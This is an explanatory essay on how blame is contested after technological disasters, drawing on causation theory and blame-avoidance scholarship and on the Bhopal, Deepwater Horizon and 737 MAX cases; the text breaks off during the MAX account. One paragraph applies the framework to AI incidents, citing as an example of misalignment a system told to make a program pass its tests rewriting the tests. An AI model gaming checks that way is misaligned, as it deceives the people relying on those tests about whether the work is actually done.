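# Who gets blamed after technological disasters, and what this means for AI incidents

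## What is a blame contest, and why can one disaster have several explanations?

A blame contest is a public dispute over what caused a harm and who should be held responsible for it. Most large technological disasters lead to one. The company that built the machine, the firm that ran it, the contractors, the regulator and the victims each give their own account of what went wrong. The account that prevails affects who pays compensation, who loses a job or goes to prison, and whether the technology stays in use. The gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019 all led to such disputes. Similar disputes have begun over artificial intelligence (AI) systems, some of which have acted against their instructions.

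These disputes can go on long after everyone agrees on the facts, because a disaster rarely has a single cause. This is easier to see in an invented accident than in a real one.

A cable car carries skiers up a mountain. Each morning the attendant tests the emergency brake from the control room, and a lamp lights up. The manufacturer wired the lamp to show only that the brake has received the signal to close, not that it has closed. The manual also tells the attendant to walk out and look at the brake. One morning he is late and skips the walk. The brake has jammed open because the company put off its servicing by three months to save money. At noon the motor is overpowered by a gust so strong that the valley sees one like it only once in fifty years. The brake does not grip, and the cabin runs back into the lower station and injures nine people.

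Lawyers call a factor a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it. All four factors in the cabin crash pass this test. If the lamp had been wired to the brake itself, the attendant would have known about the jam and kept the cabin in the station. If the servicing had been done on time, the brake would have closed. If the attendant had taken the walk, he would have seen the problem. In ordinary wind, the motor would have held the cabin on its own. An investigator could prove all four factors beyond doubt and still not know which to call *the* cause, even though the choice matters a great deal.

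| Cause chosen | Remedy | Who bears the cost | Does the cable car keep running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp design | Rewire every lamp of this type | Manufacturer | Not until the refit |
| Late servicing | Fine the company, enforce the schedule | Operating company | After an inspection |
| Skipped walk | Retrain or dismiss the attendant | Attendant | Yes |
| Gust | Little beyond an insurance payment | Insurer | Yes |

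*Sources of technology failure*, an Understanding Society essay on industrial disasters, sorts their causes into failures of the technical system, the organisation, individual behaviour and regulation, and notes that most or all of these often combine. It classes the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery as both a system failure and a behavioural one. A gauge measured the height of flammable liquid in a tower only up to ten feet. Above that, it could only set off an alarm, which staff routinely ignored, and the operators could not tell that the liquid had reached 80 feet.

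### Can anyone choose one cause on principle?

Philosophers since John Stuart Mill have argued about whether people have a principled way to pick one of an event's many conditions as its cause, a debate that *What Caused the Bhopal Gas Tragedy?* (Hanley, 2021) retraces. Mill wrote in 1843 that the real cause was all the conditions taken together, and that people singled one out capriciously, according to their purpose at the time. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, writing about the law in 1959, replied that people follow a rule and pick whatever departed from the normal course of things. They would attribute a factory fire to the spark if oxygen is always present, but to the oxygen if sparks fly all day and oxygen is normally absent.

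The rule is less useful than it seems in a blame contest, because the parties can disagree about what was normal. If every attendant skips the walk on cold mornings, only the gust is unusual, but if this attendant is the only one who skips it, his behavior is unusual too.

Hanley thinks the choice of a cause can be principled once people say what it is for. If the purpose is to prevent the next disaster, Hanley agrees with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that causes built into a system matter more than the last slip before the harm. The argument relies on what the philosopher James Woodward calls stability, the range of circumstances over which a causal link holds. The skipped walk did damage only because the brake had jammed and the wind rose on the same day. The misleading lamp and the habit of late servicing would raise the risk no matter who was on duty or whether wind, a power cut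 or a broken gear made the motor fail.

This is a good argument about prevention, but it does not settle who should pay, and a court deciding that question may reasonably choose a different cause. Hanley also points out that a party trying to escape responsibility benefits if Mill is right, because it can then agree that nobody may single out a cause.

### Explanations that protect a technology

Some explanations allow a technology to stay in use largely unchanged. *Operator error* means that the people running the system caused the accident, so the remedy is to replace or retrain them. *Misuse* means that someone caused it by using the product against its rules or outside its purpose. If the skiers had been rocking the cabin for fun, the company would surely have blamed misuse. A *freak event* is one too unlikely for anyone to have foreseen or to expect again, which is how the company will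 want to describe the gust.

An explanation that points to design or organisation has the opposite effect. If the lamp's design was at fault, every lamp of that type has the same fault, and the manufacturer faces demands for withdrawal. *Withdrawal* means taking a technology out of service, temporarily or permanently, as when a regulator grounds an aircraft type, a carmaker recalls a vehicle, or an AI company removes a model from its products. An organisational failure, such as the late servicing, threatens the firm more directly than the machine, though a regulator may bar anyone from running the machine until the firm has changed.

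### Why the parties fight over the cause

The political scientist Deborah Stone gave the classic account of these disputes in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). Stone argues that people in politics compose causal stories, and that a successful story turns a misfortune into a problem that somebody has a duty to fix. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, lists Stone's four types. In an accidental story, the harm came from nature, fate or luck. In an intentional story, someone knowingly caused it. In an inadvertent story, people acted on purpose but caused the harm unintentionally, often through carelessness. In a mechanical story, someone carried out their will through an intermediary that exercised no judgement of its own, such as a machine or a subordinate under orders.

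One fact can fit more than one of these types. The late servicing of the brake is inadvertent if a clerk mislaid the service schedule, but the injured skiers can call it intentional if a manager read a warning about the brake and chose to save the money. Much of a blame contest is therefore about what people inside the company knew and when they knew it.

Stone's account does not explain why the accused fight so hard. Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Weaver called this tendency in voters negativity bias and listed the tactics that follow from it, including keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat and passing the buck.

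Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, later distinguished blame makers, who accuse, from blame takers, whom they accuse (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016). His book *The Blame Game* sorts the tactics for avoiding blame into three types. Presentational strategies try to shape the argument through excuses, justifications or a change of subject. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible, for instance by handing a risky task to a contractor. In policy strategies, an organisation adopts a rule or protocol so that nobody has to defend a personal judgement. Many of these contracts and procedures are in place before anything goes wrong. A cable car company that hires a contractor for its brakes and writes a daily walk into the manual has part of its defence ready before the gust arrives, whether or not anyone planned it that way.

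After a crisis, people dispute what should change as well as who caused it. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009), in *Crisis exploitation*, call this a framing contest. Governments and their critics offer rival interpretations of the event, its causes and its lessons, partly to escape blame and partly to advance policies they already supported. Some say that nothing very unusual has happened, some that an outside threat has hit a sound system, and some that the crisis has exposed serious faults in the system itself. Careers and policies are both at risk, but a minister can resign while the programme continues, and a chief executive can leave while the machine stays in use.

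Weaver, Hood, and Boin and colleagues wrote mainly about politicians and officials. Their theories probably apply to companies in general terms, since companies also lose more from blame than they gain from praise. But companies answer to courts, insurers and customers instead of voters, and a company lawyer may forbid an apology that a minister would make, so the details need checking case by case.

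### Why operators so often take the blame

For companies, a more direct argument comes from the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where part of the reactor core melted in March 1979. The sociologist Charles Perrow called it a "normal accident" in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and developed the idea in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives two conditions for such accidents. The system must be complex, so that small failures can interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily understand. It must also be tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads quickly and leaves little time or slack for recovery. In such a system, some combination of small failures will eventually defeat the safeguards, however hard people try to prevent it.

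Perrow argued that owners do not want to hear this because it amounts to admitting that disaster will happen again. They prefer to call the accident "unique", like an earthquake, because then nobody is liable. Failing that, they prefer to call it "discrete", meaning that a single part or person failed and the company can fix the fault. They also avoid calling it a "calculated risk", where someone knew of the danger and accepted it, because that makes liability easy to assign. Perrow based this ranking on reasoning about liability and a handful of cases, not on a count of what owners said after a large number of accidents.

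Three Mile Island fits it well, though. Two months after the accident Babcock and Wilcox, which had built the reactor, argued at a press conference that one relief valve had failed, that the plant had the means to cope, and that the actual cause was the operators' failure to follow correct procedures. Perrow's evidence makes that hard to accept as the whole account:

- The same kind of valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants.
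- The control-room indicator showed only whether a signal had gone to the valve, and it read "closed" while the valve stood open.
- The operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they feared overfilling another part of the system, a fear that some of the manufacturer's own experts shared.
- Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had done the same thing in 1977. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox then proposed warning all the plants with this equipment, but the warning went out only after Three Mile Island.

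Official bodies examined the same errors and disagreed about their causes. The President's Commission on the accident named the operators' actions as the major cause of the accident. The Essex Corporation, a consultancy working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traced those actions to the design of the equipment, how it presented information, the emergency procedures and the training. Both explanations pass the but-for test, since the accident would not have happened if either cause had been absent.

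Perrow also saw a bias in how operator error comes to light. Operators who prevent an accident by breaking the rules get no credit, because nobody investigates when there is no accident. The encyclopedia entry adds that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident without checking for plants that ran safely under the same conditions. Blaming operators also saves money, because the plant can replace or retrain them instead of paying for an overhaul.

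In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how people with limited control over an automated system absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The French investigators listed the frozen sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, the training and the crew's responses. American news reports led with the pilots and mentioned only further down that Airbus knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

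Elish attributes this to regulation as well as careless journalism. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 never malfunctioned, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed.

In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to the manufacturer and its software rather than to the operators. The technicians could not have known what the machine was doing. The public also learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already established what was at fault. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones, in which an operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over, form most easily just after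 a highly publicised accident.

### When the convenient account is true

Operators do sometimes make serious mistakes. Elish says that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island led to the accident and made it worse. On Flight 447, lowering the nose was the standard response to a stall, and the aircraft was high enough to recover. Perrow's theory also doesn't explain every disaster. According to the encyclopedia entry, Bhopal, the Chernobyl nuclear explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes and all three were avoidable. Blaming a complex system can also comfort a manager who ignored a warning.

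Some operators mean to do harm. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the airliner into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Blaming the co-pilot suited the aircraft's manufacturer, and it was also correct. The cockpit door, which the industry had strengthened to keep hijackers out, was also a but-for cause, though hardly anyone would consider it equally to blame.

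A company's interest in an explanation is therefore a reason to check it rather than reject it. One check is whether other trained people have made the same mistake with the same equipment, as the Davis-Besse operators had. Another is whether the proposed remedy would leave the other but-for causes in place. Dismissing the cable car attendant, for example, would leave the lamp unchanged, even if everything the company says about him is true.

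AI incidents can have another cause, *misalignment*, which means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a system told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Misalignment is a kind of design failure, since the behaviour comes at least partly from how the developer (the firm that built the model) trained it, and every copy of the model may share the flaw. The developer can still offer protective explanations. It can say that the user gave a reckless instruction, that the deployer (the organisation that put the model into service) switched off a safeguard, or that the model did something so odd that nobody could have predicted it. Each of these may be true of the same incident, and each may be a but-for cause of it.

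## How did the companies explain Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon, and what was found?

Early on 3 December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, and drifted over the crowded districts beside it. Union Carbide India Limited ran the plant, and Union Carbide Corporation, an American chemical company, owned 50.9 per cent of the Indian firm. Official death tolls vary. The Supreme Court of India noted in *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023) that the judges who approved a settlement in 1989 had assumed about 3,000 deaths. The government later counted 5,295, along with more than 560,000 temporary or minor injuries.

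Union Carbide's investigators and the Indian government's scientists agreed that water had got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a chemical the Bhopal plant used to make pesticide. The company blamed a saboteur for letting the water in, while the government's scientists blamed careless maintenance.

### How the gas escaped

Much of the evidence about the night of the leak comes from the trial of the plant's Indian managers, which ended with the judgment of the Court of Chief Judicial Magistrate Bhopal in *State of Madhya Pradesh vs. Warren Anderson and Others* (2010). Tank 610 held about 42 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, and the government's scientists estimated that about 500 litres of water had entered it. Methyl isocyanate boils at 39°C and reacts with water, giving off carbon dioxide and heat. Unless something removes the heat, the reaction speeds up until the liquid boils.

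One of those scientists, R. A. Mashelkar, testified that this much water by itself would have reacted with only three or four tonnes of methyl isocyanate. Iron compounds from corroded metal made things far worse by setting off a second reaction, in which methyl isocyanate molecules join in threes and release still more heat. The residue suggested that the tank had reached 200 to 250°C. The pressure burst a safety disc and opened a relief valve, and the gas went up the vent line into the air.

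The plant had several safeguards against such a release. The table shows their condition that night, as described by the magistrate and by the chemical engineer Fiona Macleod in *Impressions of Bhopal* (2014).

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid near 0°C | Shut down |
| Nitrogen pressure | Keep water and dirt out of the tank | Almost none in tank 610 since 22 October |
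| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | Not working, and too small for a release of this size |
| Flare tower | Burn off escaping gas | Out of service, with a connecting pipe removed |
| Water spray | Soak up gas from a leak near the ground | Could not reach the top of the vent stack |

Macleod concludes that working safeguards would have prevented the catastrophe or made it much less severe, regardless of how the water got in. At the trial, the managers' lawyers argued that nobody had foreseen 28 tons of vapour escaping in two hours and that refrigeration would not have stopped it. They had a point about the scrubber, which could neutralise at most 3.5 tons, but this only moves the fault from the people who maintained it to the people who designed it.

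The defence had more trouble explaining the lack of refrigeration. According to the plant's own manual, operators were supposed to keep the liquid below 15°C, and preferably at 0°C. Defence witnesses said that Warren Woomer, an American who had managed the plant, had decided to stop cooling the stored liquid, but they could not produce a written order.

### A saboteur or a blocked pipe?

Union Carbide at first allowed that the Bhopal disaster could have been an accident, but later blamed sabotage. In March 1985 the head of its investigation said that someone could have let 120 to 240 gallons of water into the tank "inadvertently or deliberately", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*. Jackson Browning, the company's vice president for health, safety and environment, later told a symposium in London that it had "all but ruled out anything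 but a deliberate act". The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* noted that company officials had not suggested who might have had a motive.

Ashok Kalelkar gave the fullest version of the sabotage theory in May 1988, in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*. He worked for Arthur D. Little, a consultancy that Union Carbide had hired. He argued that a disgruntled worker, whom he did not name, had connected a water hose directly to tank 610. Macleod calls the evidence circumstantial. It consisted mainly of a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running, signs that staff had altered the log sheets, and a commotion during the tea break. History Today's *Clearing the Fog* adds a sketch that may have shown a hose attached to a tank. Everyone who was on shift that night disputes the theory. J. Mukund, who had managed the plant, had admitted in December 1985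 that there was "no direct evidence" of sabotage, according to the news report *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*.

The Indian government's scientists published their *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas Leakage* that same month (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985). The report traced the water to a routine job on the evening of 2 December, when workers were washing out filters and pipes more than a hundred metres from the tank. The correct procedure was to fit a metal plate, called a slip blind, to stop the water from flowing further along the pipe. According to the report, nobody fitted one, so the water backed up into a shared vent pipe and flowed to tank 610, which had lost the nitrogen pressure that would have kept it out. A press release issued with the report called sabotage "obviously an afterthought", according to a news story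 that Sikh Heritage Education reprinted.

Kalelkar had serious objections to this theory. The water would have had to climb about three metres, but with three drain valves open the hose could have raised it only 21 centimetres. Closed valves were also in the way. Two months later, investigators drilled into the vent pipe at its lowest point and found it dry. In the theory's defence, History Today points out that for part of the time only two drains were flowing, so the pressure may have been higher at first. Macleod adds that the hot gas could have cleared the pipe, or that the water could have leaked out through loose joints. These replies show only that the water could have come this way.

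The trial did not settle how the water got in. Abdul Rehman, one of the two men on the washing job, told the magistrate's court that he had seen no blind on the upstream side of the pipe. His supervisor could not remember whether the men had fitted any, but cited a log entry recording that the isolation valve was closed. The magistrate relied on the scientists' account of the water's route, but admitted that, on the workers' evidence, the route was "not certain".

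The scientists' best physical evidence was sodium in the tank's residue, which they attributed to caustic soda from the scrubber. A chemist from Union Carbide India testified that he had found far less sodium in samples taken in 1986, and that the government's team had used soft glass bottles, which can add sodium to a sample. The magistrate disregarded him because nobody had asked him to take the samples and because he had not helped the government's team, neither of which is evidence about how much sodium was in the tank.

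Kalelkar's evidence has a different weakness. Even if he was right that the water went straight into the tank, this does not show that anyone meant harm. Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, give an innocent reason why a worker might have put a hose there:

1. Union Carbide's standards called for stainless steel, because rust turns methyl isocyanate into a solid that clogs pipes. The Bhopal plant saved money by using carbon steel for its vent pipes and relied on a constant flow of nitrogen to keep them from rusting.
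2. The pumps that moved the liquid out of the tanks proved unreliable, so operators began to push it out with nitrogen pressure. To do this they had to close the vent valve, which stopped the flow.
3. The vent pipes rusted and clogged, and washing them with water became routine.
4. By late October, operators could not build up pressure in tank 610, probably because its clogged vent valve no longer closed properly. A worker who tried to clear the valve with water would have sent the water into the tank.

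Macleod describes another possibility, that a worker trying to restore the pressure connected a water hose instead of a nitrogen one by mistake. Critics reply that the two lines had different colours, labels and nozzles. Macleod answers that about 150,000 British drivers a year put the wrong fuel in their cars, despite similar precautions. Both accounts fit the missing gauge and the hose about as well as sabotage does. But nobody has produced a witness to either, and Macleod thinks it is now too late to be sure.

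Neither of the original inquiries was independent. Union Carbide paid for Kalelkar's work while the Indian government was suing the company. The scientists on the other inquiry worked for the government, which had licensed the plant and was, according to the magistrate, one of its two owners. Union Carbide refused to let these scientists inspect its similar plant in West Virginia, so they could not check the defence's claim that the two plants had the same design.

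### What the courts decided about Bhopal

No court has tested the sabotage theory in a trial where Union Carbide Corporation defended itself. Victims first sued in the United States. The company argued that the case should be heard in India, and in 1986 a New York judge agreed, partly because the witnesses and evidence were in India. The Indian government, which had taken over all the victims' claims under a 1985 law, then sued in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. In February 1989, before any trial, India's Supreme Court approved a $470 million settlement that ended every civil and criminal case. The court let the criminal cases resume in 1991.

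Sabotage might not have been much of a defence in India anyway, because Indian courts had adopted a rule of absolute liability, under which the owner of a hazardous plant must compensate victims even if an outsider caused the accident. But Union Carbide's Indian assets were worth only about a seventh of the settlement. To collect more, the government would have needed the help of American courts, where the company could have challenged the rule as unfair. The settlement avoided that problem. It also spared the company a ruling on the cause, so the company could keep blaming a saboteur without having to prove there was one. In 2023 the company's lawyer reminded India's Supreme Court that the suit had never gone to trial and that the settlement was not a finding of liability.

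The criminal case went to trial, but the American defendants, Union Carbide Corporation and its former chairman, Warren Anderson, never appeared, and the court listed both as absconders. In 1996 the Supreme Court had replaced a charge that carried up to ten years in prison with one that carried two, as Governance Now explains in *CBI sought charge-dilution in Bhopal case*. In June 2010 the magistrate convicted the Indian company and seven of its former officials of causing death by negligence. He fined the company and sentenced each of the men to two years. The men received bail at once and appealed, according to *History of the Criminal Case Outstanding Against Union Carbide* by the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a campaign group.

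The Indian managers' defence conflicted with the parent company's. They told the magistrate's court that a local employee had made a mistake and that Union Carbide Corporation had designed the plant. The magistrate accepted that the design was bad, but he did not excuse the men who had run the plant with its safeguards off. He also refused to put the blame on Mohammed Saleem, the helper who had washed the pipes, because more senior staff were responsible for the valves, pipes and tanks. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that by July 2016, a lawyer for one of the convicted managers was arguing in the Bhopal district court that sabotage had caused the disaster.

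In 2010 the Indian government asked the Supreme Court to make Union Carbide pay more because the settlement had underestimated the number of victims. Five judges refused in March 2023. They found no legal basis for adding to a valid settlement and noted that the settlement fund had run a surplus. In 1991 the court had told the government to insure about 100,000 people who might fall ill later. The government had never bought the policy, which the judges called "gross negligence". The Open University's *Bhopal 2023* reports that Rashida Bee, who leads a survivors' organisation, said the judges had ignored arguments that Union Carbide had obtained the settlement by fraud.

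The Bhopal plant closed for good in December 1984, and the company left behind the waste it had dumped there since 1969, according to *Assessment and Remediation of Hazardous Waste Contaminated Areas* (2010), by the Indian research institutes NEERI and NGRI. Union Carbide stopped making methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia, after the disaster but restarted production there in 1985. It sold its pesticide business in 1986, and the Institute plant eventually passed to the German company Bayer. In 2008 an explosion there killed two workers close to a methyl isocyanate tank, and Bayer stopped making the chemical at the plant in 2011.

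Other manufacturers had found a safer way to use methyl isocyanate before the disaster. The magistrate noted that plants in Belgium and West Germany processed the chemical as they made it and stored very little. Union Carbide's sabotage theory gave other plant owners a reason to guard their tanks better, but not to store less of the chemical.

### Deepwater Horizon and the quarrel among contractors

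Union Carbide's main opponent after Bhopal was a government, but the companies involved in the Deepwater Horizon disaster also fought each other. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the rig above, killing eleven workers. The well leaked for 87 days, and a federal judge later put the spill at 3.19 million barrels. BP was in charge of the well, but Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew. Halliburton had supplied the cement that was supposed to seal the bottom of the well.

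The crew checked the seal with a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock and watching for a change. If the cement is sound, nothing flows in and the pressure stays down. The pressure rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch on the main pipe but stayed at zero on a second, narrower pipe. According to BP's two supervisors on the rig, a Transocean crew member who later died in the explosion attributed the difference to a harmless "bladder effect". The supervisors accepted this and treated the test as a success. The crew then began to replace the heavy drilling mud, which had been holding the oil and gas down, with much lighter seawater.

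That September, BP published its own inquiry, the *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010), usually called the Bly report after Mark Bly, the BP safety executive who led it. Bly's team identified eight failures, most of them involving a contractor's work or equipment, and concluded that no single one had caused the accident. They found that Halliburton's cement had let oil and gas into the well. Transocean's crew had missed the signs for about 40 minutes and had then sent the gas through equipment that released it over the rig. The blowout preventer, a stack of emergency valves on the seabed, had failed to close the well. The report implicated BP's own staff most clearly in misreading the test, but Transocean's crew shared the blame for that. Tony Hayward, BP's chief executive, spoke of "a bad cement job" and said that the design of the well was unlikely to have contributed.

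Both contractors replied the same day. Transocean called the report self-serving and blamed BP's "fatally flawed well design". Halliburton said the report had omissions and errors, and that the well's owner, not its contractors, was responsible for design and testing.

BP was right that the cement was poor. Investigators for a commission appointed by President Obama found that, weeks before the accident, Halliburton's own laboratory tests had shown the mixture to be unstable. Chevron's laboratory then tested a similar mixture for the commission and could not make it stable either. But Halliburton had sent some of its results to BP in March, and neither company acted on them.

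Halliburton blamed the failure on BP's decision to use six centralisers instead of the 21 it had advised. Centralisers keep the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. After the accident, Halliburton ran its own computer simulations, which suggested that the number made little difference, and a manager had the results deleted. The company pleaded guilty in 2013 to destroying evidence.

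In *Deep Water* (2011), the president's commission found causes beyond the three companies. It concluded that "the root causes are systemic" and that such a blowout might well happen again without major reform. The government had let offshore drilling expand beyond what it could supervise. No federal rule required a negative pressure test, and neither the regulator nor the industry had a standard procedure for running or interpreting one.

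The commission also found that a Transocean crew in the North Sea had made a similar mistake four months earlier. They too had relied on a successful pressure test and replaced the mud with seawater. Oil and gas then rushed into the well, but the crew closed it in time. Transocean prepared a warning, but the commission found no sign that it reached the Deepwater Horizon. This near miss weakens the case for blaming the operators, as the one at Davis-Besse did for Three Mile Island.

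### How a judge and the prosecutors divided the blame

In September 2014 Carl Barbier, a federal judge in New Orleans, assigned 67 per cent of the fault to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton. He found the two contractors negligent and BP grossly negligent, which raised BP's maximum fine from $1,100 to $4,300 for each barrel spilled. The percentages reflect how badly Barbier thought each company had behaved and how much its conduct had contributed. They do not measure how much of the explosion each company physically caused, since the conduct of all three may have been necessary for it to happen.

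The misread test counted heavily against BP. Almost an hour before the explosion, a supervisor on the rig discussed the strange readings by phone with a BP engineer in Houston, and neither man stopped the work. In 2015 BP agreed to pay $20.8 billion to settle claims by the federal government and five states.

In November 2012, prosecutors also charged the two supervisors, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, with manslaughter over all eleven deaths. BP agreed at the same time to plead guilty to eleven manslaughter counts and pay $4 billion. A judge later dismissed half of the manslaughter counts against the two men because the law behind them covered people who run a ship, not people who drill a well. Prosecutors dropped the rest in December 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence and received ten months' probation. A jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence in February 2016.

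Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits these men. They had real authority and could have ordered another test. But they were the most junior BP employees in the chain of decisions, and no senior executive faced charges over the deaths.

### "We would not have drilled it that way"

BP's rivals had a stake in how the spill was explained, because new limits on deepwater drilling would affect them all. In June 2010, the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell's American business testified to a House subcommittee alongside the head of BP America. Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil said such accidents should not happen when companies design their wells properly and follow established procedures. Marvin Odum of Shell said his company would not have drilled the well the way BP did.

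This was partly true. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery had killed fifteen workers in 2005, and BP's pipelines in Alaska had leaked badly the following year. Barbier's ruling later supported the view that BP's conduct was worse than its contractors'.

But the rivals' own oil spill plans weakened the argument. Representative Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that the plans were almost identical to BP's. Three of the four, like BP's, discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico. This showed only that the rivals were no better prepared for a spill, and they might still have drilled more carefully. William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, made the stronger argument that Halliburton and Transocean worked for oil companies all over the world, so if both had made serious mistakes, the trouble could not be confined to BP.

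### What each explanation could protect

An unnamed saboteur is convenient to blame because he doesn't contest the accusation, and if he did it, the plant itself need not have been at fault. Because Kalelkar named nobody, nobody could force him to defend the accusation in court. But even if the story is true, it explains only how the water got in, not why one man with a hose was able to kill thousands of people.

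A company that blames its contractors can expect them to fight back. Halliburton and Transocean had engineers, records and good reason to spend money on proving BP wrong, and BP had the same reason to investigate Halliburton's cement. Their dispute helped put far more evidence before a judge than Bhopal's victims ever got, and the judge still assigned BP two-thirds of the fault. Spreading the blame probably works better for a company that played a small part in the disaster, or that can settle before anyone sees its files.

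Blaming one bad company did the most to protect the drilling industry. BP's rivals could admit that the well was badly designed and badly run, which would normally threaten every company using the same technology, and still say that the problem was limited to BP. Deepwater drilling resumed after a federal moratorium of less than five months, but it is hard to say how much this argument helped, because the Gulf states also wanted the jobs and the country wanted the oil.

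## Did blaming pilots keep the 737 MAX flying after its first crash?

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea thirteen minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Airlines kept flying the MAX for more than four months, until Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 more people. On both flights, a false sensor reading triggered software that pushed the nose down. Between the two crashes, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, relied on pilots to stop the software with a procedure they already knew.

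### How one sensor could bring the nose down

The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the original version worked like this:

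1. A vane on each side of the aircraft measures the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the air. If the angle gets too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls.
2. MCAS relied on one vane at a time. It started when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps in and that vane gave a reading above a set limit.
3. It tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Each movement could last about ten seconds.
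4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.
5. Pilots could end the cycle with two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's motor. After that they had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

On Flight 610, the left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair firm, had miscalibrated the left vane, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew corrected every movement until the last few.

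Boeing had rated the danger of MCAS starting by mistake as "major", the second mildest of four grades, because it assumed that pilots would notice the problem and act at once. FAA guidance gave them four seconds to do so. Boeing checked the rating in a simulator by moving the stabiliser the way MCAS would. But it did not simulate a faulty vane, which also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off alerts about airspeed and altitude. Boeing's pilots therefore did not have to work out which of several warnings mattered most, as Lion Air's did.

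Boeing also had evidence that four seconds was too short. In late 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found mentions of this test in at least six internal documents, but Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. In 2016 a Boeing employee asked what would happen if the vane gave a faulty reading. An engineer replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do on Flight 610.

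### What Boeing said after the first crash

One piece of evidence supported Boeing's faith in pilots. The evening before the crash, a different Lion Air crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the stabilizer motor. When he turned it back on, the nose dropped again, so he switched it off and the crew flew by hand to Jakarta with the control column shaking.

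After landing, the captain reported three of the warnings he had seen. He left out the shaking column and the cutout switches, the two most useful facts about the flight, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned of them.

On 6 November, eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. Boeing warned that the stabiliser could lower the nose for up to ten seconds at a time and start again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Without mentioning MCAS, Boeing directed pilots to the existing checklist for a "runaway stabiliser", which includes the cutout switches.

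The FAA made similar instructions compulsory the next day. Its staff had named MCAS in a draft, but a manager had them remove the name. Stephen Dickson, who later ran the agency, explained that the name might have confused pilots in an emergency because it wasn't in their manuals. It wasn't there because Boeing had asked in 2016 to leave it out, and the FAA had agreed.

Airlines wanted to know more, and on 10 November Boeing sent them a message that described MCAS. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS.

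Later that month, Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report. Boeing responded with a statement that described the airline's repeated attempts to repair the aircraft. It also noted that the previous crew had used the cutout switches, but that the investigators had not said whether the crew of Flight 610 had. These details were accurate, but they would have left readers thinking about mechanics and pilots. Boeing also said that the MAX was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown.

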